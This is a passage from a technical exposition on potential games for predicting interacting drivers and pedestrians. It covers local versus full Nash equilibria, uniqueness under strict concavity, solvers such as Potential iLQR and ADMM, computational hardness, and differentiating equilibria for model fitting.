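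Discretising the actions can have the opposite effect and add equilibria. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, starts with the shared utility −x1² − x2² + x1x2 + x1/3 + x2/2 on the interval from 0 to 1. The only equilibrium is (7/18, 4/9), which is also the maximum. If the players may choose only 0 or 1, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, with potentials of 0 and −1/6. At (1, 1), either player would gain by lowering their action slightly, but would lose by switching to 0, the only alternative left. A planner that searches a coarse grid of positions could likewise find equilibria that the continuous game does not have.

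### Local maxima that are not Nash equilibria

Local maxima raise a different problem. Return to the two-driver game with θ = 4, but let d = 1, so that driver 1 prefers 0.5 and driver 2 prefers −0.5. Suppose driver 2 is nevertheless ahead by a gap g. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

a1 = 0.5 − 2/(g + 1)²

a2 = −0.5 + 2/(g + 1)²

and subtracting the first from the second gives (g + 1)³ = 4. The gap is about 0.587, with driver 1 at −0.29 and driver 2 at 0.29. The matrix of second derivatives of ψ has −4 on the diagonal and 2 off it, so both eigenvalues are negative and the joint action is a strict local maximum.

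At this local Nash equilibrium, driver 1's utility is about −3.15. Driver 1 could raise it to about −2.57 by moving to about 1.11, the best position in front of driver 2, roughly 0.8 ahead. The local Nash equilibrium is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. By symmetry, driver 2 would also gain by dropping back behind driver 1.

This happens once d exceeds about 0.70. When driver 2 is ahead by g, driver 1 is 2/(g + 1)² away from the preferred position and has a utility of −4/(g + 1)⁴ − 4/(g + 1), which rises with g. The same formula gives driver 1's utility at the best position in front, with the new gap in place of g. Switching therefore raises driver 1's utility exactly when the new gap is larger than the old one. At the threshold, both gaps equal d, so d(d + 1)² = 2.

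Below that value, driver 2 going first is a full Nash equilibrium, but a rule that keeps only the highest maximum would drop it, because the potential is higher with driver 1 in front for any positive d. Between 0.70 and 4, it is only a local equilibrium. From 4 upwards, the equilibrium does not exist, because driver 1's wish to be ahead outweighs the penalty at any gap.

### The argument over local equilibria

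Geiger and Straehle use local equilibria mainly because they are easier to compute, but each one also matches a recognisable outcome, such as one car going first. Someone checking a forecast can understand "driver 2 goes first" without knowing about potentials.

Ratliff and colleagues give the behavioural reason that agents with limited rationality may look only for nearby improvements. At d = 1, driver 1 would have to pass through driver 2's position, where utility is about −4.04, to get in front. A driver who makes small adjustments and keeps only the ones that help will stay behind.

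Their other argument concerns modelling error. A local equilibrium is non-degenerate if the derivatives of all the agents' marginal utilities form an invertible matrix (in an exact potential game, this is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ). Ratliff and colleagues prove that if a local equilibrium is non-degenerate and passes the derivative test for a local equilibrium, any sufficiently small smooth change in the utilities moves it slightly but does not remove it. Full equilibria can be more fragile. When d rises from 0.69 to 0.70, the positions with driver 2 ahead barely change but stop being a Nash equilibrium. Utilities estimated from data are never exact, and it would be odd for a forecast to drop an outcome because of a difference of 0.01.

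The objection is that a rational driver would leave this local equilibrium. An action in this game is a whole plan, so driver 1 can compare going first with going second before starting either, and does not have to move gradually through driver 2's position. Low utility at the positions in between is therefore irrelevant. The objection gets stronger as d grows. At d = 3 there is still a local equilibrium with driver 2 ahead by about 0.13, where each driver has a utility of about −6.0. With driver 1 ahead, each would have about −0.96. It is hard to believe that two attentive drivers would end up with driver 2 ahead.

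Whether the objection succeeds depends on how fully the model penalises the manoeuvres needed to switch. If driver 2 is already ahead when the prediction starts, driver 1 has to accelerate hard and perhaps change lanes to get past. The two-driver game ignores this because its utilities depend only on final positions. Utilities that penalise acceleration along the whole trajectory make overtaking less attractive, so more of the local equilibria should be full equilibria. Without such penalties, some local equilibria will be outcomes that no sensible driver would accept. A forecaster can check for these by computing each agent's best alternative with the others fixed, as Engle and colleagues' inner search does, or keep them in the forecast with a low probability.

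### When strict concavity leaves one equilibrium

None of these complications arise if the potential is smooth and strictly concave. Neyman proved a stronger result, which covers correlated as well as Nash equilibria, in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997).

In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and shows each agent only its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating from its part while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise independently. In the two-driver game with d = 0, tossing a coin to decide who goes first and telling each driver where to be also gives a correlated equilibrium.

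Neyman proved that if utilities are bounded, action sets are convex and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of potential maximisers. If the action sets are also compact and the potential is strictly concave, the only correlated equilibrium has the agents play the potential maximiser with certainty.

The main idea of the proof is short. Let a* be the maximiser and a any other joint action. Because ψ is concave, its slope at a in the direction of a* is at least as large as the remaining climb:

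(∂ψ/∂a_1)(a_1* − a_1) + … + (∂ψ/∂a_n)(a_n* − a_n) ≥ ψ(a*) − ψ(a) > 0.

The left side has one term per agent, and each ∂ψ/∂a_i equals that agent's own marginal utility. If the sum is positive, at least one term is positive, and the agent for that term gains by moving slightly towards its action in a*. No joint action other than a* can then be a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a device sometimes recommends joint actions other than a*. The sum is still positive when averaged over the device's recommendations, so some agent's term is positive on average. That agent can gain by shifting every recommendation it receives slightly towards a_i*, which it can do without knowing what the others were told. The device's distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium.

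The Cournot duopoly from earlier is a simple application, since its potential is strictly concave. If each firm can produce between 0 and 12, the only equilibrium is for both to produce 4, and no mediator can get them to produce anything else by sending private recommendations that each firm is free to ignore.

Smoothness matters because the proof adds up separate moves by single agents. Suppose two people share a task that advances at the pace of the slower one, and both have the utility min(a1, a2) − (a1² + a2²)/8, with efforts between 0 and 1. This function, which is also the potential, is strictly concave and has its only maximum at (1, 1). But any pair of equal efforts is a Nash equilibrium, because one person working harder alone doesn't speed up the task, and one person working less slows it down. The function has a kink where the efforts are equal, and there the potential rises only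 if both people move, as it did at the saddle.

Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, shows that uniqueness does not require a potential. The condition, which Rosen had used in 1965 to prove that a game has only one Nash equilibrium, is that for any two different joint actions a and b,

Σ_i [∂u_i/∂a_i(a) − ∂u_i/∂a_i(b)]·(a_i − b_i) < 0.

This condition means that when the agents move from b to a, their marginal utilities shift on balance against the move. In a smooth potential game, it is equivalent to strict concavity of ψ. Ui proves that any smooth game with compact convex action sets that satisfies the condition has only one correlated equilibrium, whether or not the game has a potential. When each agent's action is a single number, the condition holds if the matrix with entries ∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j is negative definite everywhere, even if the matrix is not symmetric.

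The pursuer and evader have no potential of any kind, but they pass this test. Their matrix has −2 on the diagonal and c and −c off it. For a displacement (x, y), the cross terms cxy and −cxy cancel, leaving −2x² − 2y². However large c is, (0, 0) is the only correlated equilibrium if positions are limited to a bounded interval around 0. Ui's theorem also allows each agent's marginal utility to be multiplied by a positive weight that may vary with its own action, so it covers weighted potentials, whose weights are constant.

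Uniqueness does not rule out other coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents must decide whether to follow the correlating device before they hear its recommendation, so they have fewer ways to deviate and more distributions qualify as equilibria. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, study a class of symmetric two-person games with quadratic utilities and concave potentials. In these games, coarse correlated equilibria can improve on the Nash payoffs, but correlated equilibria cannot.

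A more serious limit for predicting drivers is that a strong collision penalty is incompatible with a concave potential. If the cars pass in opposite orders in two joint plans, the average of those plans may be a collision, and a concave potential would have to be at least as high there as at the worse of the two plans. At d = 0 the two-driver potential is −2.5 at both maxima and −4 halfway between them, so Neyman's theorem does not apply to the whole game. Once the order is fixed, however, the potential is strictly concave and has at most one maximum.

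### Lines of equilibria

A potential that is concave but not strictly concave can have a line of maxima. The adjoining-rooms game, in which each person's best response is to match the other, has the potential −(a1 − a2)²/2. This is zero when a1 = a2 and negative otherwise, so every point on the line a1 = a2 is a global maximum. If the range of actions is bounded, the first part of Neyman's theorem still applies, and every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of points on that line.

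All these equilibria are degenerate, so the guarantee against small modelling errors does not cover them. Ratliff and colleagues add a term ε·a1 to the first person's cost, where ε is nonzero. The first person now wants a1 = a2 − ε, while the second still wants a2 = a1. Both cannot hold, so every equilibrium disappears. If actions are limited to the range from −1 to 1, compactness guarantees that one equilibrium remains. However small ε is, that equilibrium is (−1, −1) if ε is positive and (1, 1) if ε is negative.

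According to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), games with degenerate local equilibria form a set of measure zero among games with twice-differentiable costs, so a game drawn at random would almost never have such an equilibrium.

But modellers do not draw games at random. If two drivers care only about keeping a gap of 1, their potential is −(a1 − a2 − 1)², and every pair of positions with that gap is an equilibrium. Giving each driver even a slight preference for some position leaves the potential with a single maximum. The predicted gap may then be reliable, but the predicted positions depend entirely on that slight preference, which may be too weak to estimate from data.

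## Computing an equilibrium and differentiating it

Algebra was enough to find an equilibrium when two drivers each chose one number. When each car's plan has 70 numbers, finding one takes a numerical solver, and fitting the model to recorded traffic also requires knowing how the solver's answer changes with the utilities. A potential function helps with both tasks, but a potential with several peaks can still be hard to maximise.

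### A coupled problem and a single one

In a general game, each agent's best action depends on the others' actions, which in turn depend on it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the agents' best responses, so if every agent computes a best response to it, nothing changes. Letting the agents respond in turn may not find an equilibrium, because one agent's progress may undo another's. In the earlier pursuer and evader game, with c = 4 and positions between −1 and 1, the pursuer's best response is twice the evader's position, and the evader's is minus twice the pursuer's, up to the limits. If the evader starts at 0.1, the pursuer moves to 0.2, the evader to −0.4, the pursuer to −0.8 and the evader to 1. From then on, both jump between −1 and 1 forever, although the game has an equilibrium at (0, 0).

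A solver can instead treat the conditions ∂u_i/∂a_i = 0 as one system of equations for all agents, but in general no single number shows whether a new candidate is better than the last. In a potential game, the same equations are the conditions for a stationary point of ψ, where all its first derivatives are zero. The solver can then accept a step if ψ rises and shorten it if ψ falls.

### Gradient ascent, best responses and Newton steps

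Gradient ascent updates all actions at once, changing each a_i in proportion to ∂ψ/∂a_i, agent i's marginal utility. If the steps are small enough given the curvature of ψ, and ψ has an upper bound, then ψ never falls and its gradient shrinks towards zero. If ψ is concave, a point with zero gradient is a global maximum and therefore a Nash equilibrium. Without concavity, it may be only a local maximum or a saddle. In the earlier example, ψ = −a1² − a2² + 3a1a2, gradient ascent from (0.5, −0.5) converges to the saddle at the origin. From almost any other starting point, it ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

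Agents can also improve one at a time. Every improvement raises ψ, so in a game with finitely many joint actions the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. With continuous actions the gains can shrink indefinitely, so the process can approach an equilibrium without reaching it. In the two-driver game with θ = 4 and d = 0, suppose driver 2 starts at 0 and driver 1 chooses the best position in front, about 0.696. Driver 2 then moves back to −0.439, driver 1 moves back to 0.521, and driver 2 moves to −0.493. Driver 2's distance from its equilibrium position, −0.5, falls from 0.5 to 0.061 to 0.007. At the start, driver 1 was indifferent between going in front and going behind, so an arbitrary tie-break decided which equilibrium the process approached.

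If the potential is smooth and strictly concave and the action sets are compact, agents who take turns playing their best responses converge to the maximum. The two people sharing a task in the previous section get stuck at any pair of equal efforts because their potential is not smooth. Without concavity, the process can settle at a saddle, but any point where it settles is a full Nash equilibrium, because every agent has compared all its options. Gradient ascent does not guarantee this. At d = 3, it can stop at the implausible local equilibrium with driver 2 ahead, which driver 1 would leave after searching all its options. That search is easy when the action is a position, but much harder when it is a whole trajectory.

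Newton's method uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of ψ, and steps from a to a − H⁻¹∇ψ. In the two-driver game, starting with driver 1 only just ahead of driver 2 at position 0, four Newton steps give gaps of 0.44, 0.85, 0.990 and 0.99997. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 gives 0.80, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.96. However, Newton's method solves for a zero gradient, which may not be a maximum. In the saddle example, its first step lands exactly on the saddle from any starting point.

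Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from successive gradients and can constrain the estimate so that every step direction points uphill. Geiger and Straehle recommend L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that stores only the last few steps, because the potential is concave on each region they search. If the curvature there is bounded away from zero, such methods reliably reach the maximum. Elsewhere they usually find a stationary point, but there is no guarantee of how high the potential is at that point.

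### Potential iLQR

For agents that steer over time, Kavuncu and colleagues solve the single control problem described earlier with the iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a standard method for planning one vehicle's motion. The solver starts with all controls at zero and simulates the agents' paths. Around those paths, it approximates the equations of motion as linear and the potential as quadratic. It solves this simplified problem exactly by working backwards from the last time step, finding the best controls at each step as a function of the state while accounting for their effect on all later steps. It then simulates the agents with the new controls and repeats the process around the new paths until they stop changing.

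They tested it on three vehicles crossing an intersection, with a penalty whenever two came within 2.4 metres of each other. With a five-second horizon, it took an average of 14 milliseconds to find a solution over 1,000 random starting conditions, compared with 89 milliseconds for iLQGames, a solver for general games that repeatedly solves a linear-quadratic approximation. With a one-second horizon, the method updated the two quadcopters' waypoints 20 times a second.

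Kavuncu and colleagues report that computation grows as n³ for their method, Potential iLQR, and as N³n³ for iLQGames, where N is the number of agents and n is the size of the joint state. Since n grows with N, doubling the number of agents multiplies the computation by about 8 for Potential iLQR, which still scales badly, and by about 64 for iLQGames.

Their theorem applies to an optimal solution of the control problem, which iLQR is not guaranteed to find. Two vehicles can pass each other on either side, so the problem has several local solutions, and the paths simulated with zero controls help determine which one the solver finds. In general, the output is a local Nash equilibrium.

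### What newer solvers achieve

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, consider drivers who are unsure of each other's intentions. Each possible intention of each driver, such as a preference for 2.4 or 3.6 metres per second, counts as a separate player. The resulting game still has a potential, but it has many more players. Their solver uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which breaks the optimisation into one small problem per player and adjusts the pieces until they agree. These are their results for an intersection with three vehicles:

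| Solver | Time with 5 players | Time with 25 players | Final cost with 25 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLQGames | 253.9 s | over 600 s | none |
| IPOPT, a general optimiser | 1.37 s | 62.5 s | 935.8 |
| Potential iLQR | 0.247 s | 40.5 s | 997.6 |
| ADMM, one process | 0.336 s | 1.65 s | 939.6 |
| ADMM, parallel | 0.055 s | 0.182 s | 939.6 |

Potential iLQR's running time grew 164-fold when the number of players grew fivefold, somewhat more than the 125-fold expected from cubic growth. It also ended at a visibly higher cost than IPOPT, a slower general optimiser, on the same problem. The parallel version uses one process per player, so part of its advantage comes from extra hardware.

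Solvers that look only for a zero gradient can converge to a saddle, as described above. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, correct the curvature before each Newton step. They factorise the symmetric part of the game's second-derivative matrix and flip the sign of any factor that would draw the solver towards a saddle. In the saddle example, an ordinary Newton step from (0.1, 0.1) goes to the origin, while the corrected step goes to (0.3, 0.2), where ψ is higher. The origin is a Nash equilibrium of that game, so the correction favours maxima of the potential over other equilibria.

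They also check whether each car is at a local optimum given the others' plans. In simulated merges with two to eight cars, the correction slightly lowered the share of runs that converged, but clearly raised the share of converged runs that passed this check. Both shares fell as the number of cars grew. For six miniature race cars, the planner took 120 milliseconds on average. It ran two solvers at once from different initial guesses, because a solver that starts from its previous plan may keep returning a plan that squeezes through a closing gap when the car should go round.

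Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, extend the approach to games that only nearly have a potential. They write the matrix in each Newton step as S + A, where S is symmetric and A antisymmetric. If R is the current error in the equations, the solver finds the step Δ by repeating

S·Δ_new = −R − A·Δ_old

so it has to factorise only S, once per Newton step. The repetition converges if every eigenvalue of S⁻¹A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and the result is then the exact Newton step for the original game. Maximising an approximate potential would give only an approximate equilibrium. For the two drivers with weights 6 and 2, the largest eigenvalue at the equilibrium is about 0.18, so each repetition removes more than four fifths of the error. For the pursuer and evader it is c/2, and the method fails once c reaches 2.

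In eight-car races with miniature vehicles, Zhang and colleagues obtained solutions in under 200 milliseconds. This measure averaged 0.00022 in simulated racing and 0.00000004 in highway merging, where each car earned a small reward for being ahead. These values describe cost functions that the researchers wrote, not the preferences of real drivers. In their merging costs, Zhang and Tsiotras reward each car a fixed amount per metre of lead. This reward splits into a term in the car's own position and a term in the others' positions, so it leaves the potential structure intact. If the reward in *PDO-Split* has the same form, the near-zero value for merging is unsurprising.

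### Stationary points and global maxima

Finding a stationary point of a potential can be much easier than finding its maximum. Suppose each of n people chooses a number a_i between 0 and 1, and each pair of rivals i and j adds a_i(1 − a_j) + a_j(1 − a_i) to a utility that everyone shares. If everyone chooses 1/2, all the derivatives are zero and nobody can gain by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and finding it takes no computation. Some global maximum has everyone at 0 or 1, where the utility is the number of rival pairs who chose differently. Maximising that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every instance would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

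Even a stationary point can be hard to find when there is no obvious one. Among classes of search problems, PPAD contains the problem of finding an equilibrium in a general finite game, and PLS contains problems solvable by local improvement, though perhaps only after exponentially many steps. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that finding a stationary point of a smooth function on a square is as hard as any problem that lies in both classes. (At the edge of the square, "stationary" means that no small permitted move gives a first-order improvement.) They also showed that the problems in both classes are exactly the class CLS (continuous local search). According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024), cryptographic evidence makes it unlikely that such problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

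Later papers proved the same hardness for simpler functions. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved it for equilibria in which players may randomise, in games where players share resources that become slower with use. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, extended it to route choice with delays proportional to traffic, and to potentials whose only terms are single variables and products of two different variables. Refining the equilibrium does not always change the difficulty. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that two standard refinements, perfect and proper equilibrium, are as hard to find as ordinary equilibrium when players do not randomise. Verifying that a given equilibrium is perfect,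 however, can be NP-hard.

All of these results still stand in late 2026 because they are reductions. They show that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for a whole class of problems, and they do not depend on any conjecture about how long a particular problem takes to solve.

For traffic forecasts, the hardness of finding stationary points is a limited concern because it applies to the worst case and to very precise answers. Gradient ascent needs at most on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the gradient below ε. Each further decimal digit can therefore require 100 times as many steps, but positions on a road need only a few digits. Missing the global maximum is a more practical danger. At d = 1, the two-driver potential is about −3.78 at the local maximum with driver 2 ahead and −1.72 at the one with driver 1 ahead. A solver that starts with driver 2 ahead will stop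 at the lower maximum, where the derivatives give no sign that a better one exists.

### The derivative of an equilibrium

Suppose the drivers in a recording keep a gap of 1.2 but the model predicts 1. Correcting θ requires knowing how the predicted gap changes with θ. Solving the game again at a slightly different θ would give an estimate, but this takes one extra solution per parameter, and a model may have thousands of parameters. Implicit differentiation instead computes the derivative from the equation that the equilibrium satisfies.

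Let a*(θ) be an equilibrium at which the gradient of the potential is zero. This stays true as θ changes:

∇ψ(θ, a*(θ)) = 0

where the gradient is taken in the actions. A change in θ affects the left side directly and also by moving a*, and the two effects must cancel:

H·(da*/dθ) + ∂(∇ψ)/∂θ = 0

Solving for the derivative gives

da*/dθ = −H⁻¹·∂(∇ψ)/∂θ.

By the implicit function theorem, a* is a differentiable function of θ near the solution if ψ is twice continuously differentiable there and H is invertible. The solution must also lie in the interior of the search region, since different formulas apply on the boundary.

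For the two drivers at θ = 4 and d = 0, with driver 1 ahead at (0.5, −0.5), the Hessian is

H = [[−3, 1], [1, −3]].

The gradient of ψ contains θ/(g + 1)² for driver 1 and −θ/(g + 1)² for driver 2. At a gap of 1, its derivative in θ is therefore (1/4, −1/4). Multiplying this vector by H gives −4 times the same vector, so applying H⁻¹ divides it by −4, and

da*/dθ = (1/16, −1/16).

Driver 1 moves forward by 1/16 and driver 2 moves back by 1/16 per unit of θ, so the gap grows by 1/8. If driver 2 stayed still, driver 1 would move forward by 1/12. But driver 2 also backs away, so driver 1 has less reason to move. The off-diagonal entries of H account for this interaction.

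Solving the game again at θ = 4.08 confirms the result. With d = 0 the gap satisfies g(g + 1)² = θ, so g ≈ 1.0099, while the derivative gives 1 + 0.08/8 = 1.01. To match the recorded gap of 1.2, the derivative gives an increase in θ of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, to 5.6. The exact value is 5.81, and a second correction starting from 5.6 would get very close to it.

One rarely needs the whole matrix of derivatives. If a single number measures the prediction error, one can solve one linear system with H and the derivative of that error with respect to the actions, then combine the solution with ∂(∇ψ)/∂θ to get the derivative of the error with respect to every parameter at once. A Newton solver may already have factorised H, in which case one can reuse the factorisation. The same formula works in games without a potential if one replaces H with the matrix of derivatives of the agents' marginal utilities,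 but that matrix is generally not symmetric and takes more computation to factorise.

### Differentiating through the solver's steps

The alternative, called unrolling, is to treat the solver as a long formula and apply the chain rule to each step. Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023) do this in *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* with Levenberg–Marquardt, a damped relative of Newton's method. They point out that implicit differentiation, which Geiger and Straehle use, requires the solver to converge to an optimum. Unrolling gives the derivative of whatever the solver returns after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has converged.

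That derivative may differ from the derivative of the equilibrium, even when the solver returns the right answer. For example, with θ = 4 and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent started at the exact equilibrium (0.5, −0.5) does not move. If the starting point stays fixed as θ changes, the derivative of the gap with respect to θ is 0.05 after one step, 0.098 after three and 0.124 after ten. The correct value is 0.125, so training with too few steps would underestimate how much θ matters. A single full Newton step from the equilibrium gives exactly 0.125, because its derivative is the implicit formula. Levenberg–Marquardt falls between gradient ascent and Newton's method, depending on the damping.

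Unrolling normally stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps, while implicit differentiation needs only the final point. But unrolling can also show how to improve the starting point, which implicit differentiation can't do because, once a solver has converged, the starting point affects only which maximum it found. Diehl and colleagues use a neural network to choose the initial controls. On recorded traffic at highway ramps, replacing the network's choices with zeros raised the error in the vehicles' joint final positions from 2.40 to 2.47 metres.

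### Unfinished solutions and nearly singular Hessians

Implicit differentiation still returns a number when the solver has stopped too early. If it stops in the two-driver game at a gap of 2, with the drivers at 1 and −1, the formula gives about 0.086 for the change in the gap, roughly a third too low. The formula assumes a zero gradient, which this point does not have, so 0.086 is not the derivative of any equilibrium. The formula also works at a saddle, where it describes how the saddle moves. Before using the derivative, one should check that the gradient is close to zero and that all the eigenvalues of H are negative.

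A nearly singular Hessian, one with an eigenvalue close to zero, can make the equilibrium's derivative very large, even at a true maximum. This happens with the smooth proximity penalty from the previous section, θ/((a1 − a2)² + 1), when both drivers prefer position 0. For θ up to 0.5, the penalty is too weak to separate the drivers, and the potential has its maximum at a gap of 0. Above 0.5, the maxima have a gap of √(√(2θ) − 1). At θ = 0.75, the gap is 0.47 and grows at a rate of 0.86 per unit of θ. At θ = 0.51, the gap is 0.10 and the rate is 4.96. The eigenvalue for moving the drivers apart is −1.47 at θ = 0.75 and −0.08 at θ = 0.51. At θ = 0.5, it is zero and the derivative is infinite.

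The derivative of 4.96 is correct only for tiny changes in θ. Extrapolating with it from θ = 0.51 to θ = 0.61 gives a gap of about 0.60, but the true gap is 0.32. A training method that relies on it may therefore adjust θ wildly. The potential is also almost flat, so a solver that stops when the length of the gradient falls below 0.001 could return almost any gap from 0 to 0.11. Adding a small amount of artificial curvature to H keeps the derivative finite but makes it too small.

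Other abrupt changes can occur even where the Hessian is nonsingular. In the original two-driver game, the outcome with driver 2 ahead stops being a Nash equilibrium when d passes about 0.70, even though the Hessian there is far from singular and the derivative changes smoothly. Implicit differentiation misses this change because it follows one stationary point and ignores more distant alternatives that an agent might prefer.

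## Dividing the action space so that each part holds one equilibrium

Geiger and Straehle divide the joint action space in advance into cells where the potential has only one peak, to avoid missing peaks. The solver runs once in each cell and returns one candidate outcome. In traffic, the cells have plain descriptions, such as "driver 1 goes first". But the peak within a cell is not always an equilibrium of the game, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of agents.

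### The definition and the theorem

Geiger and Straehle call a collection of cells equilibrium-separating if the potential ψ is strictly concave on every cell, for every parameter value θ the model allows. The condition must hold for every θ because training changes θ while the cells stay fixed.

Their theorem assumes a common-coupled game, a potential that is continuous on each cell and in θ, and compact cells defined by linear inequalities. The linear inequalities make each cell convex, so the average of two joint actions in a cell is also in that cell. Under these assumptions, each cell k has a continuous function g_k(θ) that gives the unique maximiser of ψ on the cell. If the maximiser is in the interior of the cell, it is a local Nash equilibrium. If ψ is also twice continuously differentiable there, implicit differentiation gives the derivative of g_k as −H⁻¹·∂(∇ψ)/∂θ.

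Since ψ is continuous and each cell is compact, ψ has a maximiser in each cell. If a cell had two maximisers, strict concavity would make ψ higher halfway between them than at either one, which is a contradiction. The unique maximiser on a fixed compact cell moves continuously as θ changes. If it is in the cell's interior, it is also a local maximum of ψ over the whole space, so no agent gains by a small move.

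Computing the derivative requires H to be invertible, which strict concavity alone doesn't guarantee. For example, the function −a⁴ + θa is strictly concave and peaks at the cube root of θ/4. At θ = 0, its second derivative at the peak is zero, and the peak moves infinitely fast as θ changes. The examples below avoid this problem because their squared penalties curve the potential in every direction.

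If the cells cover the whole action space, comparing their maxima also gives the potential maximiser, which is a full Nash equilibrium.

### The two orders of the two drivers

In the two-driver game, the cells are the joint actions with a1 ≥ a2 and those with a2 ≥ a1. To make them compact, let positions range from −10 to 10. Write m for the midpoint between the drivers, g for the gap when driver 1 is ahead and h for the gap when driver 2 is ahead. The potential on the two cells is then

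ψ = −2m² − (g − d)²/2 − θ/(g + 1)

ψ = −2m² − (h + d)²/2 − θ/(h + 1).

The squares curve strictly downward in the midpoint and the gap, and the last term curves downward wherever the gap is not negative. The kink at a1 = a2, which spoils concavity over the whole space, now lies on the boundary between the cells. In both cells the best midpoint is 0, and an interior maximum satisfies

(g − d)(g + 1)² = θ with driver 1 ahead

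(h + d)(h + 1)² = θ with driver 2 ahead.

For θ = 4 the solutions are:

| d | Gap, driver 1 ahead | Potential | Gap, driver 2 ahead | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.50 | 1.00 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 1.59 | −1.72 | 0.59 | −3.78 |
| 3 | 3.22 | −0.97 | 0.13 | −8.44 |
| 5 | 5.11 | −0.66 | 0.00 | −16.50 |

In the last row, the equation for driver 2 ahead has no positive solution, and the maximum lies on the boundary of the cell.

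### Highway traffic

Geiger and Straehle prove that their highway scenario has such a partition. Cars travel in one direction on parallel lanes, some of which may end. Each position has a coordinate v along the road and a coordinate w across it. At each time step, a driver's utility includes the following penalties, each with its own weight:

| Penalty | Form |
|---|---|
| Closeness | 1/(gap + ζ), summed over neighbouring cars on the same lane |
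| Distance from lane centre | (w − c)² |
| Departure from desired velocity | (δv − desired velocity)² |
| Lateral velocity | (δw)² |
| Acceleration | (δ²v)² |
| Overshooting the end of a lane | max(0, v − e) |

Here δ is the change since the previous step, δ² is the change in that change, c is the centre of the car's lane and e is the point where the lane ends. The constant ζ has the same role as the 1 in the two-driver game. The closeness penalty is the common term because it is the same for every player, and the other terms are own terms.

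Two joint trajectories belong to the same cell if, at every time step, each car is on the same lane in both and the cars on each lane are in the same order. Fixing the lanes makes c and e constants. Fixing the order determines which cars are neighbours and removes the absolute value from the gap, which becomes the front car's v minus the rear car's v. For nonnegative gaps, 1/(gap + ζ) is convex. Every other penalty is either the square of a linear expression or the larger of zero and a linear expression, both of which are also convex. The potential subtracts all of these penalties, so it is concave within a cell. The inequalities that define a cell are linear, since they only place each car on one side of a lane marking and behind the next car.

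Geiger and Straehle's argument for strict concavity relies on the desired-velocity and lane-centre penalties, which together involve every coordinate. In their experiments, however, they set most of the weights on these penalties to zero because that worked best. They kept the lane-centre penalty only at the final time step and the desired-velocity penalty only at the last six steps, so the argument no longer applies.

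The acceleration and lateral-velocity penalties can take over, provided their weights are positive. Suppose a car's last two recorded positions along the road are v₋₁ and v₀. Its next accelerations are

v₁ − 2v₀ + v₋₁

v₂ − 2v₁ + v₀

v₃ − 2v₂ + v₁

and so on. If two plans have the same accelerations, the first line forces them to have the same v₁, the second line the same v₂, and so on to the end. Two different plans must therefore differ in at least one acceleration. In matrix terms, the accelerations are La + b with L invertible, and the penalty contributes a negative multiple of LᵀL to the Hessian, which is negative definite. The lateral velocities w₁ − w₀, w₂ − w₁ and so on work the same way, with only one recorded position needed. The partition therefore remains valid with the weights used in the experiments.

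The resulting curvature is very uneven. Over 35 time steps, the acceleration penalties alone curve the potential about two million times more in the stiffest direction than in the weakest, which corresponds to a car drifting gradually from its original plan. The desired-velocity penalties at the end add curvature in this weakest direction, because such a drift changes the car's final speed.

### Two pedestrians at a crossing

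Geiger and Straehle also analyse two pedestrians who walk along perpendicular straight paths, starting at distances p1 and p2 from the point where the paths cross. Their actions are their constant speeds, a1 and a2. Each has a preferred speed, and both incur a penalty for coming close to each other, with closeness measured by the sum of their distances from the crossing point.

That sum is smallest when the faster pedestrian reaches the crossing point, because the faster one's distance changes more quickly than the slower one's. The penalty is one over this smallest sum, divided by the faster speed. If pedestrian 1 is faster, they reach the crossing point at time p1/a1, when pedestrian 2 is |p2 − a2·p1/a1| away. The penalty is therefore

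1/|p2·a1 − p1·a2|.

The expression inside the bars is linear in the speeds, positive if pedestrian 1 arrives first and negative if pedestrian 2 does. Fixing the order of arrival fixes the sign, which makes the penalty convex and the potential strictly concave. This works because of the division by the faster speed, which is more a mathematical convenience than a claim about pedestrians.

Geiger and Straehle divide the joint actions by who arrives first and by who walks faster, leaving out a thin strip of nearly equal speeds. This gives two or three cells, depending on the starting distances. But repeating the calculation with pedestrian 2 as the faster one gives the same penalty, so dividing by order of arrival is enough. The extra division by speed also has a drawback, as the next example shows.

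### At most one equilibrium per cell

Geiger and Straehle aim for cells with "exactly one equilibrium each". Strict concavity and compactness guarantee exactly one maximum per cell, but that maximum may lie on the boundary and not be an equilibrium.

For example, in the two-driver game with θ = 4 and d = 5, when driver 2 is ahead, the potential rises as the gap shrinks to zero, and the best point in that cell is (0, 0), a collision. Driver 1 prefers position 2.5 and could gain immediately by moving forward. The solver stays at the collision only because that move would put driver 1 in front, which is outside the cell. The game has just one local equilibrium at these parameters, with driver 1 ahead by about 5.11, but a solver that runs in both cells returns two modes, one of which is the collision.

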